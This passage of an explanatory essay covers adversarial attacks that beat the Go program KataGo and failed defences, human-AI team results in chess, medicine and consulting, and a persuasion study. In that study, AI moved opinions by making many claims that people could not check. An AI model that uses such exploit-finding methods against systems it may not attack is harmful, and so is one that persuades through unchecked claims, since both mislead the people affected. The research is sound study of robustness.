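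Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the method against several other leading Go programs.

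### Why no ranking by strength fits

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Such a circle is called non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and chess and Go ratings assume that it does not happen. The adversary wins 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, so it should be rated about 600 points higher. If KataGo is 1,500 points above an amateur, the adversary should be about 2,100 points above that amateur, yet the amateur beats it. No set of ratings can fit all three results.

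KataGo's training website says that it rates each new network against a variety of others to avoid this problem. But the others are all KataGo networks, which may share the same weakness.

If we treat each opponent as a task, no player in the circle dominates the others.

| Player | Against a human professional | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Nearly always wins | Nearly always loses |
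| Amateur | Nearly always loses | Usually wins |

KataGo therefore has a characteristic weakness in the strictest sense, since it fails where a much weaker rival succeeds. Its rating still predicts its results well against opponents who are not looking for the weakness.

The diagonal argument, which produces a losing sequence for any predictor, is the mathematical counterpart of this search. But Go is finite, so there is some way of playing that no opponent can exploit. No computer can find it, so every real program probably loses to some line of play. This doesn't explain why KataGo loses to this particular attack, which amateurs can see coming.

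The search also needed fairly little computation. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on a single graphics processor, or about three weeks on a hundred.

### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had been using the simplest since December 2022, starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions that contained rings. The resulting networks never lost to the original adversary. But the adversary then trained further against a defended network, with 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence had used, and won 92 per cent of games after changing its strategy only slightly.

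Another adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo without using rings. KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, then could not recapture because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position.

For their own defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one, a variant of the ring attack, won up to 90 per cent of games against it. Another adversary, trained separately against the final version, won 91 per cent when that version searched 512 positions a move. The defence made KataGo better against the attacks it had practised but worse at ordinary Go, and the original version won 66 per cent of games between the two.

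Their third defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. They estimate that the program plays at the level of the best human players when it searches 32,768 positions per move. An adversary trained against it won 78 per cent of games.

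| Defence | Win rate of earlier adversaries | Highest win rate of a new adversary | New adversary's win rate when the program searched 65,536 positions a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from known ring positions | 0% | 92% | 56% (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 91% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 78% |

The third result is weaker evidence than it seems that such an attack takes little computing power, because the adversary's total training, including its earlier training against KataGo, used more than four times as much as the transformer's.

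All three defences made attacks take more computation, and defending against any fixed attack took little. But none of them protected against an opponent that keeps learning after the program has stopped. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program while the opponent is looking for a weakness. That would also make the contest fairer, because a person would start to watch for a trick after losing to it several times.

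### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues combined a convolutional network with a transformer. They started games from 24 openings with a ring already on the board, playing each opening 30 times against the original adversary. A purely convolutional network lost 70 per cent of these games, and the mixed network lost 24 per cent. The mixed network was also stronger at ordinary Go, unlike the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence. But the adversary had not been trained against the new network, and the earlier defences also passed this kind of test.

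KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, reports that the new networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That claim is about ordinary games, so it is little evidence of what a newly trained adversary could do. In an interview published by Go Magic, Wu discusses circular groups as something Go programs still struggle with.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and in the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided fights. He had said beforehand that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

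A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best programs by playing like an idiot. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports his explanation that the program follows the player's chaotic moves and slowly loses, even with nine extra stones. He gave no results to support this claim, but it matches what Pelrine did.

Shin, playing normal Go, needed two extra stones to win a short match, while Pelrine, a much weaker player who knew the program's weakness, could win even after giving it nine. The programs were different versions, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but Tseng and colleagues report that an expert could still carry out several of the new attacks by hand against the defended programs.

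### What causes the weakness

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local method that breaks down on large groups. Similarly, someone counting doors while walking around a circular corridor may count some twice if he doesn't notice that he is back where he started. The transformer's defeat makes it less likely that this local method explains the whole problem.

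Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with its own habits and blind spots, so if it can't attack a ring of stones, it doesn't learn to defend one. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to play that nobody can exploit, but real programs stop far short of that.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues suggests that self-play is not the only cause. Their networks for the full-sized board learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games to the adversary. Perhaps the weakness arises because large rings are rare both in human games and in self-play.

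On that view, more varied training should remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues thought that much more practice against adversaries might make KataGo impractical to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues propose training on a far larger collection of attacks. But finding attacks takes a lot of computing power, 18 times as much as the defence in the nine-round experiment. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing power to find varied situations in which a game-playing program goes wrong, and needs no training of its own.

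The nine rounds are a reason for doubt, though. KataGo was trained on one kind of ring after another, and each time a small change in the ring's size or contents was enough to beat it. A person told about the attack once can defend against all these variants by capturing the stones inside the ring. More examples may eventually cover enough cases, but KataGo did not learn this general defense from the ones it was given.

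Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. It is far better than people, opponents can only place stones or pass, and it trained in a game where the other side is always trying to win. They also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and evidence from one game doesn't establish how common such weaknesses are elsewhere. But KataGo shows that a program can be far better than people on average and still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid.

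### The same test on people

Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. A program meets it if there is never a moment when a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would reliably do much better. The standard has to specify which opponents count. Otherwise, an opponent could play perfectly against the program and resign as soon as a person takes over, which is much the same device as the buddy environments.

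None of the Go programs tested met the standard. KataGo's weakness at Go is severe but narrow. People are weak more broadly and would do far worse if we reversed the standard, because KataGo could take over from a professional at almost any point in an ordinary game and improve the result.

People also have narrow weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has fins that open outwards. Measuring the lines doesn't remove the illusion, but it stops people from believing it. A viewer who sees the picture only for an instant has no time to measure. More thinking time helps KataGo too, but it still lost most games against opponents exploiting its weakness, even when it searched ten million positions a move.

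Tseng and colleagues say researchers suspect that people are largely immune to the tiny changes that fool image classifiers, but that this is still under study. They cite a 2023 paper by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, which found that such changes also influence human perception.

Nobody can search for a person's weaknesses as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues searched for KataGo's. Their adversary had a frozen copy of the program, which did not tire, kept no memory of earlier games and could be made to evaluate any position. A person would notice the trick or stop playing. Magicians search for human weaknesses more slowly, by keeping the tricks that fool audiences and dropping the ones that don't, and they have found many reliable failures of attention. It is therefore hard to say whether people have fewer such weaknesses than programs or have just been searched less thoroughly.

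In the first game of Shin's match, KataGo's second move was one that people rarely play. Shin thought it was a mistake that lost about one point, but he said it made a month of preparation useless, and he lost the game. KataGo had not trained against him. A program that could train against a copy of Shin might find many more moves like that one.

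## Whether people and machines do better together

An amateur who knows about ring attacks can see a danger that KataGo misses, and KataGo evaluates almost everything else on the board better than the amateur. A team of the two should beat either one alone, as long as the team knows when to follow the amateur. The same goes for any two partners with different weaknesses.

Suppose that a person and a machine each answer seven of ten questions correctly, and that they never get the same question wrong.

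| Questions | Person | Machine | Team that always backs the right partner | Team that tosses a coin when the partners disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 right | 3 right | 3 | 1.5 on average |
| 4 to 7 | 4 right | 4 right | 4 | 4 |
| 8 to 10 | 3 right | 0 right | 3 | 1.5 on average |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 on average |

The team gains only on the six questions where the partners disagree. If neither can tell who is right, the team does no better than either partner alone. If both had failed the same three questions, even perfect judgement about whom to trust would not have helped.

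The gain also becomes harder to get as one partner improves. If the machine gets 99 of 100 questions right and the person gets 70, again with no mistakes in common, they disagree 31 times and the machine is right in 30 of those. The person can help only by catching the machine's one mistake, and wrongly changing one of its correct answers would cancel the benefit.

### Chess played with engines

In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played the grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, explains that the machines protected both players from tactical blunders and so removed his advantage in calculation. Neither man played against an engine on its own, so the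 match could not show whether a person with an engine was stronger than the engine alone.

Freestyle tournaments, which let people enter with any help they liked, did provide that comparison. In the 2005 event on Playchess, both versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. As ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported, their ratings were 1685 and 1398, but in the final they beat a Russian grandmaster and his colleague, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5.

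In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the two amateurs attribute their success partly to knowing how each engine judged certain kinds of position. They picked about three possible moves, analysed different ones separately and then compared the engines' evaluations. At one point in the final they rejected a move that nearly all the engines ranked first, because another would force their opponent to put his queen on a worse square. They also admitted that they had probably been losing a game in an earlier round. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. One tournament is weak evidence for such a general rule, but the amateurs' method is a good example of knowing when to trust which partner.

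In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan measured the quality of play in all eight tournaments in the series, which ended in 2008. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants and about as many by engines in computer-only events. The freestyle entrants produced 42 of the 50 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move, but they took slightly less than half of the top places when he ranked performances by average error. The people may have helped to find the best move more often while making worse mistakes on other moves. Some freestyle entrants were engines playing alone, which makes the comparison less clear.

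The economist Tyler Cowen had written a book that used freestyle chess, in which people can consult engines, as a model for future work, but he soon wondered whether people would keep contributing. His blog post *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) describes the best teams of people and engines as stronger than lone engines in 90-minute games around 2008, but perhaps no longer by 2013 or 2014. These dates are rough because they come from a discussion on a chess forum. People had already stopped helping in games of a minute or less, but they still helped when they had a day for each move. Cowen expected the advantage to shrink because better engines disagree with one another less often and have fewer faults that a person can learn to recognise, such as misjudging blocked pawns.

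By 2017 the advantage of human-engine teams in tournaments had become too small to see. Late in a large online event, a forum member, Ozymandias, recalculated the standings in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. The engine Zor had 11.5 points from 20 games, and the best human-engine teams had 11. Since 85 to 90 per cent of their games were draws, half a point means very little, and the teams may have been as strong as the engine.

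In December 2017, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had taught itself chess and convincingly beaten a world-champion engine. Marginal Revolution's *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) concluded that people no longer added anything to a "centaur", the usual name for a player teamed with an engine. Earlier that year, Kasparov had told Cowen in an interview reported by Axios (2017) that even a weak player with a well-designed machine and a better interface could defeat the most powerful computer. AlphaZero's victory did not settle the disagreement, because its opponent was another program and not a team.

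People kept an advantage for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, gives an example in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In a well-known position, a published guide recommended castling, and the engines of the time agreed because it kept an extra pawn, although the resulting endgame was a draw. Edwards looked further ahead than the engines could and found a winning rook move. He thinks neural-network engines have almost ended such discoveries. He won his title with only two wins, one of them because an opponent made a clerical error. Nickel reports in *Not all draws are the same* (2025) that by November 2025 about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments ended in draws.

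The human partner therefore seems to have stopped adding much to 90-minute games sometime between about 2008 and 2017, and to correspondence games in the early 2020s. These dates are hard to narrow down because so many games are drawn, and draws would be just as common if people still helped a little but the engines rarely left anything to improve. Edwards (2023) insists that nobody can draw with correspondence masters just by running Stockfish on a laptop, and that the masters' results still take an enormous amount of human time.

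Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same chess players in ordinary tournaments, tournaments with engines, and tournaments where engines played alone after people had chosen and tuned them. Ordinary chess skill stopped predicting results once engines took part. Some people were consistently better at working with engines, but this skill was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their chess ability.

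### What 106 experiments found

Chess is a single game with unusually strong machines. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

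| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
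| The same, for creating something, such as text or a picture | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with an AI system's help than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better partner would have done alone. Teams did better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger of the two. Teams also showed a gain on creative tasks, but it could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 results. The difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant, however.

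Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. They discuss experiments that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent.

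If the partners' mistakes were independent and the team always gave one partner's answer, then by a rough calculation the team chose the right partner in about 60 per cent of disagreements on hotel reviews. Always following the AI would have been right in 69 per cent. On birds, the team chose the right partner in about 86 per cent of disagreements, while always following the person would have been right in 61 per cent. People chose well on birds and poorly on hotel reviews, although the AI was equally accurate in both tasks.

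Part of the average loss may be a statistical effect. Each partner's measured score includes some luck, so picking the higher score tends to favor the partner who was luckier. This makes the better partner look slightly stronger than it is, and the team weaker by comparison, especially in small experiments.

The way the teams worked may matter more. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided a task between person and machine in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be a loss. The review also leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone, where teams might help most.

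### Consultants, doctors and patients

In a well-known 2023 experiment, GPT-4 helped consultants with some tasks and made them do worse on another. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to the model. On 18 tasks within its ability, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe, those with GPT-4 finished about 12 per cent more, worked about 25 per cent faster, and produced work that graders rated over 40 per cent higher. The researchers designed another task that GPT-4 would tend to get wrong, because the numbers in a spreadsheet looked conclusive but details in interview notes changed the answer. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without.

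Those consultants would have done better on that task without GPT-4, but they couldn't tell that the task was beyond the model. Models have improved greatly since then, so current ones might well solve it. The experiment compared consultants with and without GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether they did better than GPT-4 would have alone.

In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients described in written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with their usual reference sources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

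Members of the public did worse with similar help. Andrew Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Three language models from 2024, working alone, identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used whatever method they liked at home. Those using the models often left out symptoms when describing the case, or did not adopt a correct suggestion from the model. In the table of ten questions, both partners see the whole question, but here the person had to describe it to the model, and much of the model's ability did not carry over into the person's answers.

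Neither kind of team did better than the model alone. These models are older than the ones now in use. A stronger model leaves fewer mistakes for a person to catch, though a person who checks its work may still prevent a serious one. Comparative advantage can also justify giving a person some of the work that a machine does better, when the machine's time is more valuable on other tasks.

### Teams of different machines

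A program can also choose which player to rely on. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) quotes a report on the work of Tom Zahavy and his colleagues at DeepMind, who combined up to ten versions of AlphaZero, each trained to play in a different style. If one version got stuck, the program switched to another. The group played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles by the mathematician Roger Penrose that ordinary engines handle poorly. So even AlphaZero, one of the strongest players in the world, had weaknesses that versions with different training could cover.

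Combining language models from different companies might similarly reduce errors, to the extent that the models fail on different questions. If three models are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote on yes-or-no questions is right 78.4 per cent of the time, but only 70 per cent if they always fail on the same questions.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. With four options, models that picked a wrong answer at random would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This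 may be because developers train them on much of the same text, or because any system that has learned from people is prone to picking certain wrong answers.

A weaker partner can be more useful than a stronger one. If a model gets 10 questions out of 100 wrong, a second model that misses the same 10 cannot help it, even if it gets the other 90 right. A third model that gets only 60 right can help if five of those are among the 10, but only if the team can tell when to use its answers.

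## Predictions that a task would stay beyond machines

A human partner is useful only while the person gets some questions right that the machine gets wrong. Philosophers and scientists have often named tasks that they expected to remain beyond machines for decades or forever. Some offered a proof, and others based their predictions on the machines of their time.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) lists things that people said no machine could do. Several are about character: being kind, friendly, beautiful or resourceful, showing initiative, having a sense of humour and knowing right from wrong. Others are about thought, such as learning from experience, using words properly, thinking about oneself, behaving in as many ways as a person does and doing something really new. The remaining four are making mistakes, enjoying strawberries and cream, falling in love and making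 someone fall in love with the machine.

Turing thought that people rarely had reasons for these claims beyond the machines they had seen, which were ugly and could each do only one thing. He thought those machines lacked variety because they had little storage. A machine that enjoyed strawberries and cream might be possible, he wrote, but it would be idiotic to build one. He also thought a machine could make mistakes, since one trying to pass as a person would put some into its arithmetic on purpose.

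Machines now learn from experience, and few people would deny that they use words properly. People haven't agreed on a test for being kind or falling in love, so whether machines can do either may never be settled.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Turing also answered an objection presented as a proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a program could list every provable statement, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unproved. He assigned numbers to the system's statements and proofs, so that a statement about numbers could also describe what the system proves. He then built a statement, G, which amounts to "the system does not prove G". If the system proved G, G would be false. The system could also prove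 that its proof of G exists, and therefore prove the opposite of G, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, so G is true. Adding G as an axiom doesn't close the gap, because the enlarged system has a G of its own.

Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. People often give wrong answers themselves, and a person who outwits one machine in this way has not outwitted all of them. He wrote that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, but there might also be other machines cleverer than those people.

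The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought the objection was stronger than this. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he argued that every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. Any consistent machine that can do arithmetic therefore has a formula G that it cannot produce as true, but we can see that G is true by following Gödel's reasoning. Lucas concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. If he was right, every machine has a characteristic weakness compared with people. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the argument would also rule out a machine with all of a human's cognitive abilities.

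C. H. Whiteley replied in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that "a kind of logical conjuring-trick" was unlikely to settle the matter. He asked what Lucas should make of the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it consistently, it is false, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. By Lucas's reasoning, everyone else would have a power that he lacks, yet nobody takes this to show that his mind works on different principles from theirs.

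One reply on C2 Wiki's *Penrose Cannot Consistently Assert* is that people may well have weaknesses of their own, but a mathematician who understands Gödel's proof can assert the particular sentence that a machine cannot. Each could then assert a sentence that the other could not, so the two would differ without either being better.

The reply also assumes that the mathematician can see that G is true, but Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. The machine can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of axioms, but a system that reproduced everything a mathematician could prove might run to billions of lines. Experts have misjudged much smaller systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system on which Gottlob Frege had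 spent years trying to base arithmetic.

Lucas's argument also seems to require us to know that we are consistent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shows how a related theorem implies that a mind that works like a machine cannot consistently believe in the consistency of its own mathematical beliefs. Someone who could be certain of their own consistency would therefore have an argument that they were not a machine, but people often contradict themselves. When a critic pressed this point, Lucas (2003), in *This Gödel is killing me*, answered "Maybe not" and held that we have to assume our consistency in order to think at all. But a machine could make the same assumption, and it would still not be a proof.

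According to Jeff Buechner, David Lewis doubted in 1969 that any finite person could follow the infinitely long reasoning that Lucas's conclusion needs. Lucas answered that his argument was a kind of debate, in which a believer in mechanism claims that the mind is a particular machine and Lucas refutes that claim. Roger Penrose published new versions of the argument in 1989 and 1994. In the later one, a mathematician knows that a system F captures all her reliable methods. Since she trusts those methods, she also trusts F together with the statement "I am F", and so accepts the G of this enlarged system. But she reached that conclusion using only what the enlarged system contains, and that system cannot prove its own G. Penrose inferred that she is not F. The contradiction could equally come from her certainty that her methods are reliable, so this version needs the same unproved premise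 as Lucas's.

Even if an argument of this kind had succeeded, it would have shown little about what work machines can do, because the G of a large program is an enormous statement about numbers that nobody has any reason to ask about.

### Chess and Go

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a different reason for doubt. In his 1965 RAND Corporation report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that no chess program could yet play even at an amateur level. He thought that good players home in on the promising part of the board without listing the alternatives, whereas a program has to count through them, and their number grows exponentially with each move ahead.

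Two years later Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, beat him. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time and had not predicted that machines would never play well, but many people have remembered his claim as a prediction. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second, the kind of counting whose limits Dreyfus had stressed. He seems to have been largely right about how people play chess, but machines could play well by a different method.

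That summer the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at Go. This was reasonable given the evidence. A Go player has about 250 legal moves, against about 35 in chess, so Deep Blue's approach would have been hopeless, and someone who had played for a few months could beat the best programs. Less than nineteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. It used neural networks to pick out a few promising moves, which is closer to what Dreyfus had said human experts do. Hut was right that the existing method would not work, but his estimate also depended on nobody finding a better one.

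### Forecasting world events

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but attribute this to the advantage of speed, which matters in few other areas. Elsewhere, they expect that skilled people are already close to the limit and that much of the remaining error is "irreducible" because the events are partly random. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

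A forecaster's score shows what irreducible error means. Suppose an event has a true probability *p*, a forecaster says *q*, and the penalty is the square of the difference between *q* and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. The average penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

If events have a 70 per cent chance of happening, a perfect forecaster has an average squared error of 0.21, and someone who says 60 per cent has one of 0.22, so a machine could gain almost nothing over the second forecaster. But suppose that half of these events really had a 95 per cent chance and the other half 45 per cent, and that more research could tell them apart. The average chance would still be 70 per cent, but a forecaster who did the research would have an average error of about 0.15. Nobody knows how many real events are like this, so the limit on forecasting accuracy is unknown.

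Evidence on whether AI can match the best human forecasters changed quickly during 2026. In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would pass them by the middle of 2027. In spring, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) led on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting, according to *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, could no longer statistically distinguish the best AI systems from superforecasters.

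On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, who had to predict things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang made the winning program in what he estimates was less than 150 hours, with a couple of thousand dollars of data and computing. It beat entries from four companies that had together raised more than $15 million.

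The people in the contest were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only four months. The rules gave the most points to those who stayed closest to the right answer for longest, so a program that constantly updates its forecasts may gain points without having better judgement. A professional superforecaster who works with one of the AI companies wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier he had argued that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he no longer thinks so. He says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

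These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because they did not deny that AI would catch up with people. If people are near the limit, AI should reach their level and stop there, so a lead that kept growing would refute the prediction.

Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance of that happening. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, he discusses a 2010 study, often used to support the opposite view, in which prediction markets outperformed simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on film takings. On sports, knowing which teams were playing and how good they were improved the forecast by 0.8 percentage points, and the market improved it by another 0.4, so whether the market's gain is small depends on what one compares it with. He points out that leagues try hard to make matches unpredictable.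 This makes sports betting a poor guide to elections, where nobody tries to make the two sides equal.

AI lags behind in some kinds of forecasting. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. In a test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In autumn 2026, specialists told Alexander they thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

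### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or a language model without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted about something neutral. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the more skilled human persuaders.

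| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the second experiment alone, so it does not add up with the other rows. The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and had a tool that showed what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

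The AI may have won because it wrote more, and faster, than the debaters. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In a further test, the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, and it tied with the coached debaters. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of true claims did, and people seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

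This undermines part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because speed mattered outside games like chess. The rest of their reasoning fits the tie at equal speed, when the model argued no better than a champion debater. But the result depended on conditions that favour a fast writer. Everyone had to type their messages, and the researchers disabled pasting, so nobody could use a prepared answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people simple tools of that sort.

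Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and the fourth experiment comes closest to testing it. People talked to the AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had criticised an earlier experiment in which people gave up £20 for charity, because many people give to charity willingly. By their standard, such small donations are hardly evidence that a machine can talk people into something dangerous.

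The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

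*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. That goes too far, though readers might take a broader claim from the original essay, that AI cannot out-argue trained people in a text chat, and that claim now looks false. Narayanan and Kapoor list their main essays up to August 2026 in *At a glance*, and none is presented as a reply to the critique. In a July 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan restated the original essay's wider argument that AI will transform society over decades, not in a year or two. That argument could be right even if both predictions fail.

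### Predictions that machines would soon do everything

Optimists about machines have been wrong as well. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The table lists his forecasts with some others.

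| Year | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing: in about fifty years, questioners will often fail to spot a computer in a five-minute conversation | Language models managed it by 2024 |
| 1954 | Leon Dostert, a linguist: machines may translate in important fields within five years | Useful systems took decades |
| 1957 | Simon and Allen Newell: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
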